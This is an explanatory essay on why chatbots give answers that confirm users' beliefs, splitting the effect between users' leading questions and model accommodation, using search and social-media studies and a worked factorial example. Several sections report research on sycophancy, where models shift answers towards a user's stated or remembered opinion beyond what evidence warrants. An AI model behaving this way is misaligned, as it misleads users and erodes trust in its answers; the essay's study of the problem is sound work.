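# Confirming Answers from Chatbots: How Much Comes from the User's Questions and How Much from the Model

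## How a belief turns into a confirming answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT often give answers that agree with what the user already thought. Some of this agreement comes from users, who decide what to ask and how to word it. Some also comes from the large language model that writes the replies, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Its replies can shift with whatever the conversation reveals about the user.

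Suppose a woman who drinks three cups of coffee a day thinks coffee is healthy and wants to learn more. She asks a chatbot, "What are the health benefits of coffee?" The chatbot replies with a list of benefits, perhaps with a line at the end about not drinking too much, and she comes away a little surer than before. Every item on the list may be true, but it is hard to tell from the reply alone how much of the slant came from her question.

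Here, a confirming answer is one that supports the user's prior belief more than a neutral answer to a neutral question on the same matter would. If the evidence on coffee is mostly favourable, a neutral answer to a neutral question will please a user who already thinks well of coffee, but that does not make it a confirming answer.

### Belief, query, answer, revised belief

She starts with a belief, which may rest on something solid, such as a doctor's remark after a check-up, or on an advertisement or something the same chatbot told her last month. The belief then shapes her query, meaning whatever she types to get information, from a few keywords to a full question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, call a query "directionally narrow" when it presumes the searcher's own view. The narrow search effect occurs when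 such queries return narrow results that leave the belief in place. A shorter name for such a query is "directional query", meaning one whose wording leans towards one conclusion.

A narrow answer becomes a problem when an honest answer would have more than one side and the question's wording picks one of them. In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, Urminsky gives an example where narrowness is fine: someone asks for the height of the Eiffel Tower and gets only a number.

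Her query might lean because she prefers to hear good news about coffee. Psychologists call this selective exposure, which *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) defines as a systematic preference for information that agrees with one's existing view. Or she may want evidence to use in an argument with a friend, in which case a one-sided list is what she wants.

But her query can be one-sided even without any such wish. People often test an idea by asking about cases where it would hold, a habit that psychologists call the positive test strategy. Peter Wason's 1960 number task shows how this works. The experimenter gives three numbers, 2-4-6, and asks for the rule behind them. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, and the experimenter says that it fits. But the real rule is "increasing numbers", so 8-10-12 fits even though the guess is wrong.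 To discover the mistake, the player has to try a triple that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1-2-3. Asking for the benefits of coffee is a similar test, because coffee could have many benefits and still be bad for her on balance.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, stress that checking cases that fit one's hunch is not irrational in itself. Following the psychologists Klayman and Ha, they note that when the thing a person is looking for is rare, checking where it ought to turn up is close to the best way to gather information. For example, a mechanic who suspects a flat battery tests the battery. The strategy misleads when the cases that fit the hunch also fit other explanations, and the person takes each "yes" as strong support for the hunch.

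Once the query reaches the model, several things can tilt the answer at once. Urminsky's explanation in the podcast starts with prediction. Asking whether to open a tea shop draws on text from quite different web pages than asking for five reasons why a tea shop would use up one's retirement savings, and the model continues each conversation in the manner of the text that fits it. The model is also trained on human feedback, in which people rate replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they liked. If people like to hear that the tea shop is a good idea, the adjusted model will tend to tell them so.

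The answer can also depend on a belief cue, which is anything in the prompt, the earlier conversation or the chatbot's stored memory that reveals what the user thinks or who they are. Some cues are explicit, but a user can also convey a belief through framing or tone without stating it (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*).

Finally, the woman reads the answer and either revises her belief or keeps it. Her next query starts from that belief, so a bias introduced at any step can carry over into the next round. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of this loop in which the user states a hypothesis, the chatbot replies, and the user updates her belief by the rules of probability before the next exchange.

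### Three prompts about coffee

A confirming answer can come from a directional query, from literal answering of that query, or from accommodation to a belief cue. Three short prompts help to tell these apart:

- "What are the health effects of coffee?"
- "What are the health benefits of coffee?"
- "I'm sure coffee is good for me. What are the health effects of coffee?"

The model's reply to the neutral question is the baseline. That reply may be slanted for or against coffee, but coffee lovers and coffee haters who ask it get the same slant, so the slant does not depend on the user's belief.

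The prompt that begins "I'm sure" contains the neutral question word for word, so if the answer changes, the question cannot be the reason. Testing this takes many runs, because a model's replies also vary by chance. The change that a belief cue makes to a model's answer when the question stays the same is called accommodation. A study has a fixed-query design if it keeps the question identical and varies only the belief cue or the system that answers.

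"What are the health benefits of coffee?" is a less clear-cut case, because both the user and the model contribute to the result. The user asked only about benefits, and the model listed benefits and little else. This is literal answering, in which a one-sided question gets a one-sided answer no matter who asks it. A directional query leads to a one-sided answer only if the model answers literally. If the model had covered benefits and risks in fair proportion, the same question would have produced a balanced answer.

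None of this requires the chatbot to know anything about the woman. A stranger with a new account who asks for the benefits of coffee can get the same list. This differs from two older worries about online information, filter bubbles and echo chambers. In a filter bubble, as Urminsky describes it, a platform learns about a user and selects material to suit them without their asking. In an echo chamber, people choose whom to listen to.

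The three prompts do not separate the sources perfectly, because wording can also reveal a person's views. Two people may have the same policy question in mind, but if one asks about "illegal immigrants" and the other about "undocumented migrants", each reveals something about their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats contested wording, loaded premises and information about the user as three distinct signals, any of which can convey a political position. The word "benefits" might work in the same way on a small scale. A model that lists only benefits may be answering the question literally, or it may be responding to the hint that the user likes coffee. One could check by having a declared sceptic ask: "I'm sure coffee is bad for me. What are the health benefits of coffee?" A model that only answers literally would give the sceptic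 the same list, while one that also accommodates the user should give a shorter or less enthusiastic list.

### Whose doing is a literal answer?

When a model answers a question literally, it is disputed how much of the confirming answer comes from the user and how much from the model. The user chose the wording, but the developer trained a model that keeps to it.

The confirming answer can reasonably be attributed to the user, who asked for benefits and got them without any flattery. A student preparing one side of a debate would type the same words and would not want to read about insomnia. But the woman in the example wants to know whether coffee is good for her and happened to phrase the question badly. A doctor who heard the same question in person would probably not stop at the benefits. Leung and Urminsky treat this as a basic dilemma in the design of search tools, between giving the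 most relevant results and giving a broad range. A broadened answer, the alternative to a literal one, covers more sides of a matter than the query asked about.

Both intuitions appear in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version, since revised, says that the factual side of an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". It also says that a model should generally fulfil requests for a perspective from any point on the spectrum of opinion. In its example, a user asks for an argument for capping city buildings at three storeys, and the approved reply makes the case without raising objections. The coffee question falls somewhere between these rules, because it concerns facts but also reads as a request for one side. A list of true benefits changes no facts but leaves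 out the risks. Another rule forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. That might favour a broader answer, though it is a stretch to say that a model asked for benefits has withheld the risks.

Researchers also differ in how they classify a model's response to a question that assumes its own answer, such as "Why is coffee so good for the heart?" In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) define a framing effect as a change in a model's responses when the framing of a question changes but the evidence, and the fact it determines, stay the same. On their account, the model is reasoning from the assumption in the question, not giving in to social pressure from the person. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues group loaded premises and user information together as "ideological mimicry", because in both cases the answer moves towards the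 position signalled in the interaction. The distinction makes little difference to a user who ends up misinformed, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the model, which is why literal answering has its own category here, separate from both neighbouring ones.

### When agreement is a fault

Nothing so far makes agreement wrong, since the user may be right. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, contrasts asking whether a particular drug will work for one's condition with asking what the best drug would be. It notes that the first question, though leading, need not be dangerous, because the drug the patient named may well be the appropriate one.

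Accommodation isn't always wrong, either. If the coffee drinker mentions that she is pregnant, the answer should change, because doctors advise less caffeine in pregnancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat even a user's bare opinion as evidence and move somewhat towards it. Sycophancy is accommodation that goes further than the evidence warrants. To find the excess, they compare the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of the same opinion from an unnamed third party. "I'm sure coffee is good for me" and "someone is sure coffee is good for me" are about equally poor evidence on coffee, so if the user's version moves the model further, evidence doesn't explain the extra movement.

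Shapira and colleagues prefer to judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whatever the truth turns out to be. Some earlier work judges roughly by results, calling sycophancy "regressive" when a right answer turns wrong and "progressive" when a wrong answer turns right, though *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) cautions that the progressive kind may just be appropriate updating. Shapira and colleagues' rule seems better, because a model that drops its warning about sleep merely because the user sounded certain has given her certainty too much weight, even if later research clears coffee entirely.

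### Slanted answers and slanted reading

Even if the reply is balanced, the woman might linger over the paragraph on benefits and skim the one on risks. Leung and Urminsky distinguish this selective attention from the habit of asking leading questions, although the term "confirmation bias" commonly covers both. A reader can also misjudge the source. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) uses "bias blind spot" to mean recognising bias in an AI that disagrees with you but not in one that agrees.

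A slanted answer can mislead even someone who reads it without bias. Batista and Griffiths argue this using an ideal reasoner who weighs every piece of evidence correctly. She assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses *h*, tells the chatbot her favourite, *h\**, and gets back an example *d*. She then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying her prior belief in each hypothesis by *p(d|h)*, the probability of seeing that example if the hypothesis were true. When the examples are drawn from the world as it is, this leads her towards the truth. But if the chatbot draws them from *p(d|h\*)*, the world as it would be if she were right, the same rule makes her more and more confident in *h\**, whether or not it is true.

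In an invented example, suppose she considers two hypotheses equally likely. If "coffee is mostly good", 80 per cent of research findings would favour it, and if "coffee is a mixed bag", 50 per cent would. Each favourable finding multiplies the odds of "mostly good" by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so five of them raise the odds to about ten to one. But if the chatbot picked only favourable findings, she would have seen five under either hypothesis, and the odds should have stayed even.

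She mistakes a selected sample for a random one, and her chance of correcting for this depends on where the slant came from. If she asked for benefits and got them, she can see the cause in her own question and could in principle allow for it. But if she asked a neutral question and the model adjusted its answer to something in its stored memory of her, nothing on the screen shows her that the answer is slanted.

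### Why the source matters

A remedy aimed at the wrong source may do very little. If a developer trains a model until the words "I'm sure coffee is good for me" no longer change its answers, a woman who asks for the benefits of coffee will still get a list of benefits. If a school teaches its pupils to phrase questions neutrally, but their chatbot keeps a record of every opinion they have told it, that record can still influence its answers. Broader answers would help with directional queries, even from people who don't realize their queries lean one way, but they would irritate a debater who deliberately asked for one side and would not help a reader who skips the paragraph on risks.

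## How to divide the total between user and model

Whether it is more useful to change how people ask or how chatbots answer depends on how much each contributes. Researchers have attempted this kind of division before, first for interviews and later for Facebook, Google and YouTube. Their methods carry over to chatbots fairly well, but the size of the user's share still depends partly on which steps one counts as the user's.

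### Leading questions and agreeable answers

Zuckerman and colleagues (1995), in *Hypothesis Confirmation*, had one group of people question another about their personality traits and then draw conclusions about those traits. The questioners tended to follow the positive test strategy, which means asking questions where a yes supports the idea being tested. For example, someone testing whether a stranger is outgoing is more likely to ask "Do you enjoy parties?" than "Do you like spending evenings alone?" The people answering said yes more often than no, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Their answers therefore tended to support whatever idea the questioner was testing, and the questioners drew their conclusions accordingly.

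Some invented numbers show how the two habits combine. Suppose the stranger is exactly middling, so that honest answers would be yes to half of any set of questions. A yes to a question about outgoing behaviour, or a no to one about solitary behaviour, counts as a point for "outgoing", so the correct score is five out of ten. If an interviewer asks eight outgoing questions and two solitary ones, honest answers give four points from yeses and one from a no, which makes five. If the interviewer asks five of each but the stranger says yes 70 per cent of the time, the average is 3.5 points from yeses and 1.5 from noes, which is also five. The score is wrong only when the questions are lopsided and the stranger says yes too often, which gives 5.6 plus 0.6, or 6.2. On these assumptions neither habit causes an error alone, so it is hard to say what it would mean for one of them to be responsible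 for most of the error.

Zuckerman and colleagues found that more diagnostic data, meaning answers that distinguish more sharply between hypotheses, led to greater confirmation bias. People were already getting too many yeses, and more diagnostic questions gave each yes more weight.

### Facebook, Google and YouTube

The best-known attempt to make this division online followed news stories through Facebook. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for the company, used the records of 10.1 million US users who stated their politics in their profiles. They scored each story by the politics of the people who shared it and called a story "cross-cutting" if it came from the side opposite the reader's. They measured how much cross-cutting news remained after each step on its way to the reader.

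Friends made the largest difference for liberals. About 45 per cent of the news liberals would have received from random users was cross-cutting, compared with 24 per cent of what their friends shared. For conservatives, the share dropped from 40 to 35 per cent. Facebook's ranking algorithm then made cross-cutting stories 8 per cent less likely than like-minded ones to appear on screen for liberals, and 5 per cent less likely for conservatives. When stories did appear, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on cross-cutting ones, and conservatives 17 per cent less likely. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. However, clicking had a larger effect than ranking only for conservatives.

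Facebook's ranking and its users' choices can be treated as successive stages whose effects multiply. A liberal's chance of seeing and then clicking a cross-cutting story is roughly 0.92 × 0.94, or 0.86, of the chance for a like-minded one, and a conservative's is 0.95 × 0.83, or 0.79. Christian Sandvig (2015), in *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study*, objected that the two stages can't be traded off against each other at all, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. That goes a little too far, but he has a point about what the stages mean. The click figures describe how people chose from a filtered feed, and nobody knows how they would have chosen from an unfiltered one. The ranking also takes account of past clicks, so part of the algorithm's effect comes from the user's own history.

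A story's position in the feed also complicates the division. According to Sandvig's reading of the study's appendix, users are 10 to 15 per cent more likely to click a link at the top of the feed than the same link in fortieth place. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted their click figures for position, and their ranking figures count only whether a story appeared. If the algorithm moves cross-cutting stories down the page without removing them, neither set of figures includes the effect.

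Sandvig and the Facebook researchers also disagreed about who was in the sample. Sandvig calculated that only about 4 per cent of Facebook users state their politics in a usable form. The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the figure was 25 per cent of active US adults, though they agreed that such people are plausibly more interested in politics than most.

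Much more data did not settle how much the algorithm contributed. In an exchange of letters, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing disputed a study by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and others of what 208 million US Facebook users could have seen, and did see, around the 2020 election. Facebook's ranking appears to separate liberal and conservative audiences further if one scores whole websites, but Messing pointed out that the overall difference more or less disappears if one scores individual web pages. González-Bailón and Lazer answered that the overall figure masks opposite effects, since ranking increased segregation in what users and Facebook pages shared and greatly reduced it in what came from groups. The share attributed to the algorithm thus depended on the unit of measurement and on which content one added together.

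Even the user's choice of friends may not be entirely their own. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed made their political opinions more conservative and led them to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. A division like the Facebook one would attribute those accounts to the user's own choice of network.

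Web search is closer to a chatbot because the user has to type something. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to save the Google results that volunteers saw, and also collected records of the links they followed and the sites they visited. The results pages came from 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), then calculated the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

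| Partisan gap in news sources | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For scale, 0.134 is about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' choices drove contact with partisan news more than Google's algorithm did. They also found that the small gap in what Google showed came largely from what people had searched for. In 2020, for example, strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the text of the queries.

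This counts the query as the user's contribution, which is sensible if the worry is that Google secretly tailors its results to each person. But when a partisan query brings up partisan sites, the search engine has also contributed by answering it literally, and a different engine might have mixed in other sources. This matters more for chatbots. Much of the gap in the table appeared when people chose among the links they were shown. Someone reading a chatbot's reply usually has no page of rival sources to choose from, so most of the division between user and model has to be made within the step where Robertson and colleagues found the smallest gap. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies echo chambers, warned in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain against extending the Google result even to social media, where in his view confirmation bias and algorithmic selection produce echo chambers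 together.

Robertson and colleagues could observe what people did with Google, but not what the same people would have read without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to make this comparison for video in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They explain that records of real viewing can't show what a person would have watched without recommendations. Bots that click on recommendations can't show the effect of recommendations either, because a person who ignored every recommendation might have ended up with videos just as partisan.

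They therefore ran bots in sets of four. All four logged in and watched the same 60 videos from one real person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. Another always played the top "up next" video, a third played random videos from the sidebar, and the fourth played random videos from the homepage. They did this for 125 people, 93 of whom came from a group that watched a lot of far-right news. They deliberately included these people because such viewing histories made up only about 1 per cent of the wider sample.

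"Preference" here means the partisan score of the videos the person had watched minus the score of the videos the recommendations led to. It was 0.029 for the "up next" recommendations, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. All three are positive, so the recommendations led to less partisan videos than the people had watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material.

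The subtraction assigns everything left over to the user. But the real person also watched those 60 videos on a site full of recommendations, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe preferences and platform as influencing each other. Their measure of preference is the viewer's behaviour after years of using YouTube. Their 2023 preprint lists other limits: the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, the viewing data came from desktop computers, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

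The same team's other experiment is closer to a fixed-query design. Bots watched either 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switched to a moderate person's videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after about 30 moderate ones, regardless of how many far-right videos the bots had watched. The homepage adjusted more slowly after the longer history. Both groups had switched to the same kind of moderate videos, so the lasting difference on the homepage came from what YouTube had retained about the viewer.

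### Four scores and three effects

With a chatbot, one can compare every combination of prompts directly, because the same model will answer them all. Let *Y(q,c)* be how confirming an answer is. The query *q* is 0 if it is neutral and 1 if it is directional, leaning towards the user's belief. The belief cue *c* is 0 if it is absent and 1 if it is present. For the coffee drinker, *Y(0,0)* is how confirming the answer is to "What are the health effects of coffee?" and *Y(1,1)* is how confirming it is to "I'm sure coffee is good for me. What are the health benefits of coffee?"

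The following scores are invented. Each might be the percentage of points in the answer that favour coffee, averaged over many runs.

| | No belief cue | Belief cue |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral query | 50 | 58 |
| Directional query | 70 | 84 |

Three effects account for the differences:

- Wording effect: *Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)* = 70 − 50 = 20
- Cue effect: *Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)* = 58 − 50 = 8
- Interaction: *Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)* = 84 − 70 − 58 + 50 = 6

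The total is 84 − 50 = 34, which equals 20 + 8 + 6. The cue effect is accommodation measured on a neutral question. The interaction, 6, is what the two effects produce together beyond their sum. Without it, the last score would have been 78.

An interaction can also be negative. If the model already answers a request for benefits with almost nothing but benefits, a cue can do little to make the reply more favorable. The last score might then be only 72, for an interaction of −6. In the interview example, by contrast, the wording and acquiescence effects are both zero, and the interaction makes up the whole error.

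The size of the interaction also depends on whether one adds or multiplies the two effects. In the table, directional wording multiplies the neutral score by 1.4 and the cue multiplies it by 1.16, which together would give 81.2. If the model had scored exactly that, adding the effects in points would leave an interaction of 3.2, while multiplying the ratios, as in the Facebook calculation, would leave none.

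### Which effect to count first

If we build up the total in steps from the neutral prompt, the split depends on the order of the steps, because the interaction is counted with whichever change comes last. Changing the wording first gives the wording 20 points and the cue the remaining 14. We could equally well add the cue first, which gives the cue 8 points and the wording 26.

| | Wording | Cue | Wording's share of 34 |
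|---|---|---|---|
| Wording counted first | 20 | 14 | 59% |
| Cue counted first | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| Average of the two orders | 23 | 11 | 68% |

The data give no reason to prefer one order over the other. A person may type "I'm sure coffee is good for me" before or after the question, but the model receives the entire prompt before it replies.

The average in the bottom row is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than apart. Each member's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. With two factors, this always splits the interaction in half, so the wording's share is 20 + 3 = 23 and the cue's is 8 + 3 = 11. When the interaction is −6, the shares are 17 and 5.

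The Shapley value is fair in that it treats the factors alike and its shares add up to the total, but it doesn't reveal anything further about the model. In the interview example, it would assign half the error to the questioner and half to the respondent. That is a reasonable way to divide the total, but it doesn't mean that two separate causes each produced half the error. If a study reports only the averaged figures, 23 and 11, readers also can't tell whether there was an interaction, which the four scores would show.

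### How often each case comes up

A strong effect may matter little overall if it rarely occurs, or if it pushes some answers towards users' beliefs and others away from them. Some people ask questions that lean away from what they already believe. A coffee lover might ask about coffee's risks because her doctor mentioned them.

Suppose a quarter of queries are directional. Of these, 60 per cent lean towards the user's belief and 40 per cent lean against it, and the wording shifts the answer by 20 points in the direction of the lean. These figures are also invented; the next section covers the measured rates. Out of 1,000 queries, 750 are neutral, 150 get answers that are 20 points more confirming, and 100 get answers that are 20 points less confirming. The net gain is (150 × 20) − (100 × 20) = 1,000 points, or one point per query.

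A weaker effect can easily contribute more to the total than a stronger one if it occurs more often. Suppose the cue effect is 8 points and the wording effect is 20. If the chatbot has some record of the user's view in half of all conversations and leans towards it each time, the cue adds 4 points per query on average, four times as much as the wording does.

Reading the average of one point as "hardly any effect" would also be misleading, because a quarter of the answers are still 20 points away from what a neutral question would have produced. If some people consistently ask in the direction of their beliefs and others consistently ask against theirs, the average will be close to zero even though some users see slanted answers every day.

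To include the interaction, we need to know how often directional wording and a cue occur together. Multiplying their separate rates would be wrong if people with strong opinions are more likely both to state them and to ask leading questions. We also need scores for queries that lean *against* the user's belief, with and without a cue, which the two-by-two table lacks. A model told that the woman loves coffee might soften its list of risks, and we can't calculate by how much from the table's scores of 50, 70, 58 and 84.

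### What a study has to randomise

To measure the wording effect, a researcher has to randomly assign which version of a question the model gets, and neither version can hint at what the user believes. Comparing answers to questions that people worded themselves doesn't isolate this effect. People who ask for the benefits of coffee may also differ from other users in the products they ask about or the health details they mention, and any of these differences could change the answer. Records of real questions should be used to find out how often people use each wording, because experiments with assigned questions can't show this.

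Measuring the cue effect requires fixing the question and varying the cue at random, and the result depends on which question is fixed. In the invented example, the cue adds 8 points when the audit uses neutral questions and 14 when it uses questions about benefits. Two teams could therefore measure the same model correctly and get results that differ by nearly a factor of two.

Only a factorial experiment, which runs all four combinations, can identify the interaction. Comparing a neutral prompt with a typical believer's prompt gives the total of 34 but no way to divide it. The interaction is also harder to measure than the wording effect. Its estimate uses four averages instead of two, so its statistical error is about 1.4 times as large for the same number of runs per combination. In the example, the interaction is less than a third the size of the wording effect, so a team would need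 about 22 times as many runs per combination to measure it with the same relative precision.

Wording can itself reveal a belief, and randomising doesn't entirely solve this problem. If "benefits" suggests to the model that the user likes coffee, then *Y(1,0)* contains a faint cue even though the researcher has marked the cue as absent, and the wording effect includes some accommodation. An experiment that also included the declared sceptic who asks about benefits would help to detect this.

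### Who is charged with literal answering?

So far, "wording" has stood for the user's contribution and "cue" for the model's. But the wording effect requires both a one-sided question from the user and a model that answers it literally. A second model that always broadens its answers would score 50 on both coffee questions without a cue and 58 on both with one, so it would show no wording effect and no interaction. Thus 26 of the original 34 points (20 from wording and 6 from the interaction) depend on the user and the model together, much as the error in the interview needed both a lopsided questioner and an agreeable respondent.

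The user's share is the 68 per cent in the table above if literal answering is attributed to her, and zero if it is attributed to the model. One can also count literal answering as a third factor and apply the Shapley rule again, over six possible orders. The 20 points depend on both the wording and the literal answering, so each gets 10. The 6 points depend on all three factors, so each gets 2. The cue keeps its 8. The totals are then 12 for the wording, 12 for the literal answering and 10 for the cue, and the user's share falls to 35 per cent.

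One could even attribute 100 per cent to the user, since the woman chose to type "I'm sure coffee is good for me". The argument is less convincing when the cue comes from a stored memory of something she said in the spring.

A share may be the wrong thing to calculate for someone choosing a remedy. Persuading the woman to ask neutrally lowers the score from the full 84 to 58, a reduction of 26 points. Making the model answer broadly has the same effect. Stopping the model from responding to the cue lowers the score to 70, a reduction of 14. The three reductions add up to 66 points, more than the total of 34, because the first two remove the same 26 points.

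## What people ask when they choose their own questions

The effect of one-sided wording depends on how often people ask one-sided questions and how often those questions favour what they already believe. Researchers have only begun to measure this for chatbots. Psychologists have spent much longer studying the related question of what people choose to read when offered both sides.

### Choosing what to read

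The psychologist Leon Festinger gave the classic explanation in 1957. People find it unpleasant to hold thoughts that clash, such as "I smoke" and "smoking causes cancer", and he called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. To avoid it, people who have committed to an attitude, belief or decision look for information that supports it and neglect information that doesn't.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies of whether people prefer information that agrees with them, with just under 8,000 participants. Typically, participants stated an opinion or made a decision, then picked from a list of titles or summaries, half of which supported their view or choice. In one of the earliest studies, from 1961, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose a speech to hear. Most chose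 the speech that agreed with them.

On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations (*d* = 0.36). Hart and colleagues convert this into odds of 1.92 to 1. At those odds, someone choosing between two articles, one from each side, would pick the agreeable one about 66 per cent of the time and the opposing one about 34 per cent.

The average also hides a lot of variation:

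| What differed between groups | Preference for agreeable information (*d*) |
|---|---|
| The issue touched on people's values | 0.51 |
| The issue did not | 0.24 |
| People had little confidence in their view | 0.45 |
| People had a lot of confidence in it | 0.23 |
| Agreeable information was more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Opposing information was more useful | −0.39 |

Festinger's account fits the first four rows fairly well. People have more to defend when an issue touches on their values, and those who feel sure of their view have less to fear from the other side. The last two rows need a different explanation. Someone preparing for a debate wants to know what the opponent will say, and someone defending her own view in writing wants arguments for it. The finding that people preferred opposing information when it was more useful comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis,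 but it suggests that people can seek out the other side if they have a reason to.

### Choosing what to ask

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked some women to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and others to find out whether a stranger was an introvert. The women prepared for an interview by choosing 12 questions from a list of 26. They preferred to ask for signs of whichever trait they were testing for, and their questions led the strangers to behave in ways that fitted it.

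The positive test strategy is enough to produce this pattern, even in people who have no wish to be right. Cognitive dissonance does not explain it very well, because the experimenters had supplied the hypothesis and the women had no reason to care whether a stranger turned out to be an introvert.

Klayman and Ha defended this strategy in 1987, and an invented example shows why it can be sensible. Suppose that 10 of the 100 foods a woman eats give her migraines. She suspects 10 foods, but only 5 of them cause migraines. If she tries a food she suspects, there is a 50 per cent chance that she learns she was wrong about it. If she tries one she doesn't suspect, that chance is 5 in 90, or about 6 per cent. Testing a food she suspects is therefore nine times as likely to reveal a mistake.

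This works because a food can fail the test. "Is coffee good for the heart?" is a similar test, since the answer might be no. But a chatbot that answers "What are the health benefits of coffee?" literally will list some benefits whether or not coffee is good for her overall. Klayman and Ha's defence therefore applies much better to the yes-or-no question than to the request for a list.

Hart and colleagues left question-choice experiments out of their analysis because a question that tests a hypothesis can bring back an answer that contradicts it. Choosing a question is therefore not the same as choosing agreeable information, so their figure of 66 per cent doesn't apply directly to chatbots, where users choose the questions.

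Writing a question also differs from picking an article because the person sees no list of options. Article titles often make clear which side each article takes, and the list shows titles from both sides. Someone writing a question has to think of the other side herself. But she can ask a neutral question, whereas the usual experiment offered only articles for and against. People might therefore show less bias when they write questions than when they choose articles, or they might show more because nothing reminds them of the other side.

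### Search terms in people's own words

Leung and Urminsky measured this for Google searches. In their Study 1a, 768 people recruited online rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated the direction of each term from 1 to 7. For caffeine, 1 meant "more related to health risks" and 7 meant "more related to health benefits". Any rating other than 4, the midpoint, counted as directional.

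The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two are rough estimates from those results, explained underneath.

| Topic | Directional terms | Correlation with belief | Directional terms that lean towards the belief | Excess of belief-consistent terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 63% | 7 points |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 79% | 9 points |
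| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 72% | 4 points |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 73% | 8 points |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 71% | 14 points |
| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 79% | 8 points |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. For caffeine, 0.13 squared is 0.017, so beliefs account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in search terms. Even for coronavirus they account for less than 6 per cent, so people's search terms are a poor guide to their opinions.

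The correlations are low partly because most of the terms don't lean at all. To see what happens among those that do, suppose that people fall into two equal camps with equally strong opinions, and that every directional term leans equally far. Let *p* be the share of terms that are directional and *t* the share of those that lean towards the writer's own belief. The correlation is then

*r* = √*p* × (2*t* − 1).

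For caffeine, 0.13 = 0.5 × (2*t* − 1), so *t* is 0.63. Of every 100 search terms, about 16 lean towards the person's belief, 9 lean against it and 75 are neutral, so the excess is about 7 points.

This calculation simplifies people's opinions. Fans and sceptics of coffee might both type "caffeine side effects", for example, which would throw it off. Still, it shows that a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a fairly marked tendency among the minority of people who write directional terms. The effect on the average answer is much smaller. If directional wording shifts an answer by 20 points, as in the invented coffee example, an excess of 4 to 14 per cent would make the average answer only 0.8 to 2.8 points more confirming.

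In Study 1b, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search term for it. The correlation between their beliefs and their search terms rose to 0.34, explaining about 12 per cent of the variation. Leung and Urminsky ran this study because people usually search for things that concern them, and the result suggests that studies with assigned topics may understate how closely searches follow beliefs.

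The increase may also have arisen because people in Study 1b chose different foods, whereas each correlation in Study 1a compares people who were searching on the same topic. Some foods are widely seen as healthier than others. Someone who names kale probably thinks it is healthy and may type "kale benefits", while someone who names diet cola probably has doubts and may type "diet cola risks". The correlation would then partly reflect which foods people chose, and we could not use it to determine whether two people who disagree about kale search for it differently.

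Only 8 per cent of people in Study 1b said they had chosen their search term to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. This counts against Festinger's explanation, at least for searches of this kind, although people may not notice such a motive or want to admit it. The result fits the positive test strategy better. A person who has heard that kale is good for you may look up its benefits because those are what she has heard about.

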